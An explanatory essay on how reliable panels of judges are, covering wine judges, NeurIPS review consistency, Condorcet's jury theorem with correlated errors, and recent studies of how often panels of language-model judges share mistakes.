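Luck could easily produce a figure like that 47%. A wine with a 12% chance of Gold at each of five competitions, whatever its quality, has a 47% chance of winning at least one. A producer who keeps entering will probably win a medal to print on the label, and shoppers won't know about the other entries. This doesn't show that the wines were equally good. Producers seldom pay to enter a wine they think is bad, so the judges may have been trying to separate wines that were similar in quality.

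In 2012 Robert Ashton reviewed the research on wine judges and compared the judges with six other professions, including medicine, auditing and weather forecasting. On average, a wine judge's two scores for the same wine correlated at about 0.50, and two different judges' scores correlated at about 0.34. Both correlations tended to be higher in the other professions. One likely reason is feedback, since a forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while a wine judge rarely finds out that two of the glasses held the same wine.

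Taken together, the two averages put the variance in wine scores that is common to all judges at about 34%. Another 16% comes from preferences that individual judges hold consistently but don't share. The remaining half changes from one glass to the next, even when the same judge scores the same wine. This division is approximate because the figures come from different tastings, but it suggests that carelessness or fatigue matters more than differences in taste.

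These figures also limit how closely a typical judge's scores can track quality. If the judges in a large pool correlate with one another at 0.34, their scores cannot on average correlate with any single standard of quality at more than √0.34, or 0.58. The average score of a four-judge panel has a reliability of 0.67, which raises the limit to 0.82. How close the panel comes to that limit depends on how much of the 34% of variance the judges share reflects quality.

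### The NeurIPS committees

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment tested whole panels in the same way. The organizers duplicated a random 10% of the submissions. They recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for these papers and divided them at random between the two copies. Each copy had its own area chair, who managed the reviewers and recommended a decision, and the two area chairs reported to different superiors. The committees didn't know about the experiment, but the authors did, because they had to reply to two sets of reviews.

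The committees reached opposite decisions on 203 of the 882 papers, or 23.0%. They accepted 22.7% on average. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would disagree on 35.1% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so the real committees disagreed about a third less often than chance would predict. Kappa is calculated the same way. The result is similar to 2014's, although submissions had grown more than fivefold.

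Authors care more about how often the committees disagreed on accepted papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other would have rejected 50.6%, so about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated its review with different reviewers. If the committees had chosen papers at random, the figure would have been 77%.

Some of these papers were close calls. Area chairs could mark decisions that might go the other way, and counting those cases as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. Authors who saw only the rejection would have had good reason to think the decision was clear. Some of that unanimity may have come from discussion, since reviewers on a committee can read one another's comments before the decision.

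Rejections look more dependable than acceptances, mostly because they are more common. A second committee would have accepted only 14.9% of the papers that the first one rejected, but a committee choosing at random would have accepted 22.7% of them, so the improvement over chance is again about a third. However, Cortes and Lawrence later compared scores with citations and found separate evidence that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than strong ones.

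The committees agreed least about which papers to highlight. One chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. If the conference had accepted only papers chosen this way, a second round of reviewing would have replaced 89% of them, compared with 97% under a lottery. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that these choices also took account of how widely a paper would appeal, which may be harder to agree on than whether it is sound. Even so, a young researcher whose career benefits from such a talk probably owes more to luck than one who only had a paper accepted.

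The scores suggest a problem with treating reviewers as independent. Cortes and Lawrence found that the two committees' average scores for a paper correlated at 0.55 in 2014, and considered this consistent with their model's figure of 0.50. But 0.50 is the model's correlation between two single reviewers. Papers had at least three reviewers on each committee, and with three the Spearman–Brown formula gives a correlation of 0.75 between the averages. Cortes and Lawrence's simulation also overestimated agreement. In the simulation a second committee confirmed about 63% of acceptances, while the real one confirmed about half, though they note that the sample was small enough for chance to explain the difference.

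One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced one another. A model fitted to their scores would then have counted the effect of that influence as part of the paper's quality, even though it was absent from the other committee's scores. If so, agreement within one committee overstates how far a second committee would agree.

More careful reviewing might not remove the remaining disagreement. In a survey at the 2021 conference, Beygelzimer and her colleagues asked authors with several submissions to rank their own papers. Even two people who had written the same papers together, and so knew them well, disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

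### Whether agreement is a mark of expertise

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that experts in the same field ought to agree. His example was three pathologists who examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease. They should pick out the same signs on a slide, rate those signs alike and combine them in a similar way. If two of them disagree about how severe the disease on a slide is, at least one is wrong. Einhorn regarded agreement as a necessary condition of expertise, which allows for the possibility that people who agree may still be wrong.

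There is also an argument that agreement counts in the experts' favour. Dorussen, Lenz and Blavoukos (2005), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Expert Interviews*, draw on Condorcet's mathematics of juries to show that agreement among experts can indicate validity. The idea is easiest to follow with two experts who answer yes-or-no questions independently, each with a competence of *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with a probability of

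p² + (1 − p)²

Two experts who are right 60% of the time agree on 52% of questions, and two who are right 90% of the time agree on 82%. So experts who agree often are probably accurate.

Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the experts are right more often than wrong and make their mistakes independently. Two people who are each right 10% of the time also agree on 82% of questions. Dorussen and colleagues applied their framework to interviews about the making of a European constitution, and found more agreement on the issues that mattered most. Perhaps the experts knew more about those issues. They may also have read the same newspapers, which would have raised their agreement whether or not the newspapers were right.

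The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau looked for ways to identify experts when the correct answers are unknown. They thought agreement was the wrong test, and called one of their essays *The Vice of Consensus and the Virtue of Consistency*. A whole profession can share a mistake, and anyone who recognizes it will look incompetent for disagreeing with the rest.

The nine teachers show how this could happen. Suppose a tenth joins who ignores handwriting but is otherwise like them. Her marks correlate with quality at 1 / √3, or 0.58, while each colleague's correlate with it at 0.50. But her marks correlate with any colleague's at only 0.29, while theirs correlate with one another at 0.50. A foundation that dropped the teacher who agreed least with the others would therefore drop its best marker.

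Weiss and Shanteau proposed assessing judges individually, without comparing them with one another. An expert should give different scores to different items, and the same score to the same item when judging it again. They divided the variation between items by the variation within repeats of an item, so a high ratio indicates expertise. Someone who gives every essay the same score would not qualify. The measure also suits fields like livestock judging, where Shanteau found that judges repeated their own ratings almost perfectly but agreed with one another only moderately.

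But a teacher who marks essays solely on their handwriting would get a very high ratio, because she separates the essays sharply and does it the same way every time. Weiss and Shanteau accept that a high ratio does not guarantee validity. Their method doesn't penalize a judge for disagreeing with the others, but it can't show whether that judge has noticed something real or is consistently mistaken.

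The obvious way to settle the dispute is to study tasks with known answers, as Alison Ashton did for accounting research in 1985. Accounting researchers had long used agreement among auditors as a substitute for accuracy because they seldom had the correct answers. In two sets of predictions with known outcomes, Ashton found that people who agreed more with others also tended to be more accurate.

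That is real support for Einhorn's side, and it is expected wherever most errors are private, because people who make fewer private errors end up closer both to the truth and to one another. It is less helpful to someone judging poems. Researchers rely on agreement most in fields where they have no correct answers to check against, and there nobody can repeat Ashton's test to find out whether the errors are mostly private.

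Einhorn and his critics are also partly talking about different things. When pathologists disagree about a slide, they cannot all be right, so poor agreement counts against the group, though not equally against each member. A hospital can learn a lot about whether to trust its pathology department from how often its pathologists disagree, but it would need other evidence to decide which of them to promote.

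### When agreement is the answer key

AI developers face the same difficulty when they test a model on work that nobody can check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm. There is no way to look up which of two proposals is better, so they took experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers and looked for cases where the researchers agreed.

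In a study by Baig and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored alone, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The study compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair assigned to the same question. The preferences matched 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, compared with 50% expected by chance.

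Agreement rose clearly above chance, to 68%, only when the researchers had discussed a question and then reported strong confidence in their scores. From these judgments, Baig and colleagues kept only those where the researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the official answer on these pairs 77% of the time. Another researcher had scored both proposals in 50 of the pairs, and agreement on those was 83%.

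Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, the highest of the 19 models tested. 100% is not a reliable benchmark for that score, because the official answer to each question is one researcher's preference, and a single researcher supplied about 40% of the answers. On 16 pairs, most of the other researchers' scores went against the official answer, so a model that disagreed with it there might well have been right.

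We can roughly estimate the score a flawless judge would get from the formula for two independent experts. If the official answers and the other researchers' preferences are equally likely to be right, and their mistakes are independent, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time. A flawless judge would score about 87%, because it would lose marks wherever the official answer was wrong. A score of 60% would mean that Fable 5 had picked the better proposal about 64% of the time.

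These estimates depend on the mistakes being independent. If the researchers share a bias, for example towards the kind of experiment they run themselves, a flawless judge could score well below 87%, and a model with the same bias could beat it. The 77% figure would look the same whether or not they shared a bias, as the reliability of 0.90 did for the nine teachers. It also comes only from pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for being clear. A developer using a model to sort a typical batch of proposals will mostly face pairs of the kind on which the researchers agreed about half the time.

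Part of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers exists because they were judging different things. The researchers and the models were both told not to worry about how well a proposal answered the question, but the models tended to reward good answers anyway. When the question was visible, Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals written for different questions and 31% on pairs written for the same one. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on the same-question pairs by 17 points on average. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But nearly all the models scored at or below chance on these pairs when they could see the question, and a panel of models would have agreed on many of the wrong answers.

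A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion. More time would probably help with the 17% of disagreements that Baig and colleagues traced to somebody misreading the text. It would do less for the 23% that came from different expectations about, for instance, how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Careful researchers could discuss that at length and still disagree, and they would have to run the experiment to find out who was right.

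## Why a majority can be right more often than its members

A panel can be right more often than any of its members, even if the judges never speak to one another. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed how in his 1785 essay on majority decisions. Scholars largely forgot his argument, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, until Duncan Black rediscovered it in the twentieth century.

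### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose a panel takes a majority vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, such as whether a patient's infection is bacterial. Condorcet assumed that every judge has the same competence, *p*, and that *p* is above one half. He also assumed independence, meaning that whether one judge is right has no bearing on how likely the others are to be right. If the number of judges, *n*, is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

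P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n, so each term is the probability that exactly k judges are right. If three judges each have competence 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648.

According to the theorem, this probability rises as the panel grows and approaches 1. If competence is below one half, the result reverses.

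| Number of judges | Majority right, competence 0.6 | Majority right, competence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 9 | 0.733 | 0.267 |
| 25 | 0.846 | 0.154 |

In a large group, the majority can be almost certain to be right even if each member is only slightly more likely to be right than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that if 100,000 independent voters each have a 0.51 probability of being right, the majority will be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

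To see why accuracy rises, suppose two more judges join a panel of three. They can change the verdict only if the first three split two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. With a competence of 0.6, the newcomers correct a wrong verdict 10.4% of the time and overturn a right one 6.9% of the time, so accuracy rises by 3.5 percentage points. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gives the general gain from enlarging a panel from n − 2 judges to n:

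(2p − 1) × C(n − 2, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)ᵐ, where m = (n − 1)/2

Only the first factor can be negative, and it is negative whenever p is below one half.

If judges vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the law of large numbers implies that the share of correct votes settles near 60% as more judges vote. Anything above 50% is a majority, so the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty.

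Even a judge who is right about most items can have a competence below one half on items of one kind. Suppose 5% of essays are outstanding. Each teacher recognizes an ordinary essay as ordinary 98% of the time, but an outstanding one as outstanding only 40% of the time. She is right about 95.1% of essays. A majority of 25 such teachers, voting independently, is right about 95.8%, but it recognizes only 15% of the outstanding essays. The foundation would find more of them by asking one teacher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* discusses a similar difficulty, the problem of "incredible truths", which people fail to recognize because they are so specific and unlikely.

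Applying the theorem to medals and marks requires a version that allows more than two answers. Morreau proved one in 2021 for panels that take the median, or middle, grade. Suppose the judges grade independently, have the same tendencies, and are each less than 50% likely to grade too high and less than 50% likely to grade too low. The median then becomes more reliable as the panel grows. A judge can meet this condition on errors while picking exactly the right grade only 30% of the time. The condition is hardest to meet at the ends of the scale, where all mistakes are in the same direction. For example, a wine that deserves Gold can only be graded too low.

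### Judges of unequal competence

Suppose one judge on a panel of five is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 60% of the time. When the strongest judge is right, she needs at least two of the others to agree with her, which happens 82.1% of the time. When she is wrong, at least three of the others must be right to outvote her, which happens 47.5% of the time. A simple majority is therefore right 0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475 of the time, or 78.6%, compared with 90% for the best judge alone. She would need 32 colleagues like the other four before a simple majority did as well as she does alone.

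Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out a better way to count the votes in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). It applies if the judges are independent, both answers are equally likely at the outset, and each judge is equally accurate whichever answer is right. The panel should then give each vote a weight of

w = log(p / (1 − p))

and choose the answer with the larger total. The fraction is the odds that the judge is right, which are 9 to 1 at a competence of 0.9 and 1.5 to 1 at 0.6. Each independent vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favor by that judge's odds. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the answer with the larger total is also the more probable one. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) derives the rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best way to test one hypothesis against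 another.

In natural logarithms, the strongest judge gets a weight of 2.20 and the other four get 0.41 each. Their combined weight is 1.62, so they can never outvote her, and the best rule for this panel is to follow her judgment. Six judges with a competence of 0.6 could outvote her if they all agreed, but letting them do so would raise accuracy only from 90% to 90.1%.

Weighting is more useful when a panel has several strong judges. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) discusses a panel in which two judges have a weight of 1/3 each and the other three have 1/9 each. The first two decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't. If the first two are each right 90% of the time and the others 60%, the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a simple majority and 90% for either strong judge alone.

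A judge who is right only half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the opposite of her vote is usually right. In practice, organizers have to estimate each judge's competence, and poor estimates can undo the benefit of weighting. If they can't tell which judges are more competent, they have no reason to give anyone extra weight.

When the judges are equally competent, the chance that the majority is right depends only on the margin of the vote, so eight votes to six is as strong as two votes to none. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84.5% of the time after either vote. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, use the 8–6 vote as an example for people who put the same question to several AI models. Before anyone sees the votes, a majority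 of 14 models that are each right 70% of the time has a 93.8% chance of being right, so a close vote is a good reason to be less confident.

Good panels are often split, so a split vote is not a good reason to think a panel has failed. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time will have at least two votes on each side about 61% of the time, even though the majority is almost never wrong.

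### What the judges have in common

Keeping judges apart does not make them independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from communicating. Most of them will be wrong together if the published figures make banks look healthier than they are, if the economists all rely on the same faulty theory, or perhaps if the weather gives them all a headache. Learning that one economist was wrong is then a reason to expect that another was too.

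One way to restore independence is to hold these common causes fixed by considering only cases with the same evidence, theories and weather. The remaining differences between the economists, such as how well each one slept, are private to each of them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the general principle that events which do not influence one another become independent once we hold all their common causes fixed.

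Dietrich (2008) points out in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that this makes Condorcet's other assumption hard to defend. Judges may be right in most criminal cases, but suppose an innocent defendant confesses to protect the real murderer. The confession will lead most judges to the wrong verdict, and a larger panel is more likely to convict. An observer can see that the evidence suggests guilt, but she cannot tell whether it is misleading unless she already knows whether the defendant is guilty.

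Condorcet's argument requires judges to be competent and their errors to be independent over the same set of cases. Judges can reasonably be assumed competent across a large mix of cases, but their errors are correlated across that mix. Independence is a reasonable assumption within a single case, where nobody knows whether the judges are competent.

Suppose each judge has a 0.8 probability of being right on 80% of cases and a 0.3 probability on the other 20%, where the evidence the judges share is misleading. Within each kind of case, their errors are independent.

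| Number of judges | Right on ordinary cases | Right on misleading cases | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 78.6% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 80.4% |
| 13 | 99.3% | 6.2% | 80.7% |
| 25 | 99.96% | 1.7% | 80.3% |

Each judge is right 70% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, a majority of 25 would be right 98.3% of the time. But as the panel grows, it becomes almost certain to be right on ordinary cases and wrong on misleading ones, so its accuracy approaches 80%, the share of cases that are ordinary. Accuracy peaks at 13 judges, because adding more improves results on ordinary cases only slightly, while the panel loses more of the misleading cases that a smaller one sometimes gets right by luck.

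Unanimous verdicts are also weaker evidence than they look. If nine independent judges with a competence of 0.7 all gave the same answer, that answer would be right 99.95% of the time. In the example, a unanimous verdict is right only 93% of the time, because the same evidence sometimes misleads all nine judges.

Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors in a courtroom and members of many expert panels share the same evidence. Everyone on a grant panel reads the same application. A twentieth reader may help correct a careless reading, but if the applicant's preliminary results were a fluke, the application will mislead her too.

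### The competence-sensitive theorem

Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a new version of the theorem with assumptions that can plausibly hold together. They assume that the judges are independent once everything they have in common is fixed. All the judges still have the same competence on any one case, but it can vary between cases and sometimes fall below one half. They replace Condorcet's assumption about competence with a tendency to competence, which requires that, for any x, a competence of ½ + x be at least as common as a competence of ½ − x. For example, cases where competence is 0.7 must be at least as common as cases where it is 0.3.

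Under these assumptions, enlarging a panel never makes it less accurate and normally makes it more accurate. Its accuracy approaches

P(competence above ½) + ½ × P(competence exactly ½)

which is below 1 if some cases mislead the judges. With 80% ordinary cases and 20% misleading ones, the limit is 80%.

The example in the table doesn't meet the new condition, because competence is 0.3 on a fifth of cases and never 0.7. That is why accuracy can fall after 13 judges. Suppose instead that competence is 0.8 on 60% of cases, 0.7 on 20% and 0.3 on 20%. For a panel of any odd size, its accuracy at a competence of 0.7 and its accuracy at 0.3 add up to 100%. Because those two groups of cases are the same size, the panel's gains on one cancel its losses on the other as it grows. The panel keeps improving on the remaining 60% of cases, so its overall accuracy rises from 68% with one judge towards 80%,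 and never falls.

When the condition fails, the loss can be much larger than the slight decline in the table. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, half the problems are easy, with a competence of 0.99, and half are slightly misleading, with a competence of 0.49. A single judge is right 74% of the time, but a very large panel is right only about half the time, because its majority is almost always right on the easy problems and almost always wrong on the misleading ones.

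Condorcet's claim that larger panels do better therefore holds, provided that cases that mislead the judges are not too common compared with cases that point equally clearly to the right answer. It also depends on the judges being equally competent, since adding much weaker judges can make a panel worse. The claim that a large enough panel is practically infallible is much harder to defend. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that large groups can still converge on the truth if the average covariance between voters, a measure of how much their errors coincide, becomes small as the group grows. That might happen if each new judge brought new evidence, but not if every judge reads the same file. Where correlation persists, as *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds for majority votes among AI models,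 some error remains however many voters there are.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even unlimited new evidence may not be the exception. If each doctor runs a separate test on the same patient, something unusual about the patient's body might make all the tests unreliable.

In the example, an organizer with a limited budget would waste money by expanding the panel from 13 judges to 25. But a better laboratory test that turned half of the misleading cases into ordinary ones would raise the limit on the panel's accuracy from 80% to 90%.

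### When there may be no right answer

All of these theorems assume that one answer is right, and that it would still be right if the panel voted the other way. That is easy to accept when judges vote on whether a wine is contaminated, but harder when they vote on whether it is beautiful. Black, who rediscovered Condorcet's theorem, rejected the idea of an independent standard of correctness even for elections.

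If a judgment of taste only expresses what someone likes, it can't be mistaken, so when 25 judges prefer the same wine, there are no errors for their votes to cancel out. Their vote is still evidence of what they like, and perhaps of what similar drinkers like.

The right answer can still depend on people, as long as it doesn't depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a standard a society has already constructed would be enough. The joint verdict of Hume's true judges would also be enough, and a larger jury might then provide better evidence of that verdict. But under Hart's "scorer's discretion", where the panel's choice cannot be mistaken, adding judges would not make the choice more likely to be right.

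Organizers can avoid some of this difficulty by asking judges what most people would prefer. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish between voting for what one prefers and voting for what one believes the majority prefers. A competition could ask its judges which wine most customers would enjoy, and a public tasting could later show whether they were right. If judges voted for their own favorites instead, their votes would be useful only to the extent that customers shared their tastes.

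Even someone who believes there are facts about beauty has to show that judges recognize them more often than not. Dietrich argues that persistent incompetence is unstable, because people who notice they are usually wrong can start reversing their judgments. But a judge of paintings may not get the chance to notice, unlike an economist, who can check whether a predicted recession happened.

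## What shared errors do to a panel

Judges who make the same mistakes provide less information than their number suggests. Similarly, a pollster learns less about a country from nine people on one street than from nine people in different towns. In 1965 the survey statistician Leslie Kish published a formula that converts such a sample into an equivalent number of independent respondents, and it also works for judges.

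### The effective number of judges

Suppose *k* judges score the same item, and each judge's error has a variance of *V*. If the errors are independent, the error of the judges' average has a variance of *V*/*k*. If every pair of errors correlates at *r*, the variance is *V*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate:

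n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation, r, of 0.391 are equivalent to n = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18, independent judges. A tenth judge would raise n by only 0.03, and a panel of any size with that correlation can't exceed 1/r, or 2.56. With a correlation of 0.2, nine judges would be equivalent to 3.46 independent judges, which is above that limit.

The Spearman–Brown formula uses the correlation between judges' marks, while this one uses the correlation between their errors. Marks should correlate because good judges all respond to the same quality, but errors should not. Among the nine teachers who favor neat handwriting, the errors of any two correlate at 0.33. The nine are therefore equivalent to only 2.45 teachers with independent errors, even though their average has a reliability of 0.90.

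### Nine language models, two votes

The 0.391 figure comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which tested nine LLM judges from seven model families. Developers often build panels from different companies' models, hoping the models will make different mistakes.

In two of the three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges read a pair of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they picked the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. A hundred people had already answered each item, and their most common answer counted as correct.

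| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Shortfall from independent voting, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |

The shortfall is how much less accurate the panel was than it would have been if the same judges had erred independently. Kohli simulated independent votes from each judge's record on easy, medium and hard items, so that judges all doing worse on hard items would not count as shared error. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, which may not be what makes an item hard for a model. With ten levels of difficulty instead of three, difficulty explained between 13% and 34% of the shortfall, depending on the dataset.

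The panel beat its average member, which was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items. But on SNLI and AlphaNLI, following the best judge would have worked better than voting, although someone without the answers wouldn't know which judge that was.

Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. On MNLI, errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from competing companies, had the most strongly correlated errors of any pair, at 0.60. Rewording the instructions barely changed the effective number, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. The more elaborate ways of combining votes that were stable enough to rely on recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

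All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of these. If the judges had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been wrong about once in 5,000 times, but it was wrong about once in 11.

A judge counts as wrong here, though, when it disagrees with the majority of 100 annotators, so the standard is itself a panel's verdict. On 22 of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the official answer. A faulty answer key can make good judges look as if they share errors. Suppose nine independent judges each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the key is wrong on 10% of the questions. On those questions, most of the judges will disagree with the key together. Their apparent errors will correlate at 0.39, and anyone who trusts the key will conclude that the nine are worth only 2.18 independent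 judges.

That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. It was 1.99 on RewardBench, a test that has its own answer key and has judges choose the better of two AI responses.

The answer key matters more when Kohli compares models with people. Kohli estimates that ten annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. But the annotators' own majority set the answer key, so if most of them misread a sentence in the same way, a model that read it properly was marked wrong. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether people share fewer errors than models or just different ones.

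### More votes from the same models

Kohli's judges voted once each. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead asked each of five openly available models every question 25 times and pooled the 125 answers per question. The questions, each with two possible answers, included 100 about facts, 100 about common sense, 100 about events after the models' training, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

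None of the five rules tested for choosing an answer reliably beat a single answer from a single model. The rules were: a majority vote, the single most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by how popular the model expected an answer to be, and the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks whichever answer gets more votes than the models predicted. Repetition sometimes seemed to help. For example, GPT-oss-20B's majority was right on 80% of the factual questions, compared with 74% for its individual answers. On the questions about later events, every rule stayed close to 50%, though with 100 questions the margin of error is about ten points either way.

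Some of the worst results need careful interpretation. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam fell to 5.7%, far below guessing, but the exam's creators had kept questions that leading models failed, so it was likely to mislead a majority of models. On the common-sense questions, GPT-oss-120B's individual answers were right 65% of the time, but its majority answers were right only 41% of the time. These figures imply that the model was right at least 40% of the time, on average, on the questions its majority got wrong. A model that undecided should often change its majority answer when asked again, but the models' majority answers on these questions changed only 1.5% of the time when the researchers varied how randomly they sampled answers. A difference in scoring may explain part of the gap between 65% and 41%.

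A simpler explanation for the main finding is that asking a model again mostly produces the same answer, and different models often make the same mistake. In a separate check on competition mathematics, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models got a problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

The researchers also showed models 10,000 random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D for each. There was no correct answer, but some pairs of models still agreed well above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. Kappa already corrects for two models both choosing the same letter often, so the models must have been reacting to particular strings in similar ways.

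Groups of models can still be useful for forecasting. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected probabilities from 15 models on questions from a prediction market. A weighting learned from 160 settled questions forecast 94 later ones better than any single model did. The known outcomes provided an outside check, which the voting rules in *Consensus is Not Verification* did not have.

### When wrong answers scatter

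Consensus did much better in Liu's *LLMs as a Jury* (2026). Four models from different companies each solved a problem once, without seeing one another's work. Their most common answer determined which of a single model's 12 solutions to accept. Liu compared this method with four reward models, which are trained to score solutions.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the panel chose a correct solution 96.6% of the time and the reward models between 92.8% and 95.6%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the panel scored 35.9% and the reward models between 26.8% and 32.3%. The panel's lead over the best reward model was small enough to be chance in both cases, but the panel needed no training. On a set of olympiad problems, the panel scored 72.6%, compared with 65.4% for a majority vote among the 12 solutions.

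The errors of these four models correlated at 0.47, which by the formula makes them equivalent to only 1.66 independent judges, so they were not unusually independent. They benefited from the form of the answers, because people who get a calculation wrong can arrive at different numbers, while everyone who gets a yes-or-no question wrong gives the same answer.

If five independent judges are each right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 31.7% of the time. If the question instead has so many possible answers that no two judges make the same mistake, the right answer gets the most votes whenever at least two judges choose it, which happens 66.3% of the time.

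Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the success of voting in mathematics to programs that check the answers. Liu's panel had no such program when it chose, so the members' scattered mistakes are probably the better explanation. Liu also used a different test, comparing the panel with reward models and repeated samples, and accepts that voting does not beat the strongest member when the others are much weaker.

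Wrong answers do not always scatter. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of the MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of the GPQA questions, and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with up to ten options per question. In the GPQA cases, the models shared a convention or rule of thumb, such as giving a result in the unit textbooks normally use.

### How often every judge is wrong

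Two panels can have the same average correlation and perform very differently. Imagine two panels of three judges, each answering 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Number of questions | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges right | 55 | 40 |
| Exactly one judge wrong | 0 | 45 |
| Exactly two judges wrong | 45 | 0 |
| All three judges wrong | 0 | 15 |

If the mistakes fall evenly on the three judges, each judge in either panel is wrong on 30 questions, and any two judges are both wrong on 15. Both panels have an error correlation of 0.29 and an effective number of 1.91. Yet the majority is right on 55 questions in Panel A and 85 in Panel B. Someone who always knew which judge to trust could get all 100 right with Panel A, but only 85 with Panel B, because no judge is right on the other 15.

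The all-wrong rate is the share of questions on which every judge is wrong. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no method of picking one of the judges' answers can be right more often than 1 minus this rate. This limit applies even to methods that weight the votes or choose a different judge for each question.

Adding judges may not lower the rate much either. In Chen's model, a share *s* of questions defeats everyone, and on the rest each judge errs independently with probability *e*. All *k* judges are then wrong with probability

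s + (1 − s)eᵏ

If *s* is 5% and *e* is 20%, the all-wrong rate is 5.8% for three judges and 5.0% for either nine or nine hundred.

Chen gave 330 competition problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based only on how errors correlated between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. Its predictions were accurate for two models and got worse as the group grew. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

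Multiple choice had the opposite effect in Chen's study to the one in Liu's. For each of 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen removed the options from 79 questions, there were ten that every model got wrong. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will often guess correctly. Options therefore make it easier for judges to agree on a wrong answer, but harder for all of them to be wrong. Five LLM judges marked the free-form answers, so any errors they shared would have affected the count. The best model scored 85% on the multiple-choice version, while Liu's panel scored 36%, which suggests that something in Liu's set-up held the models back.

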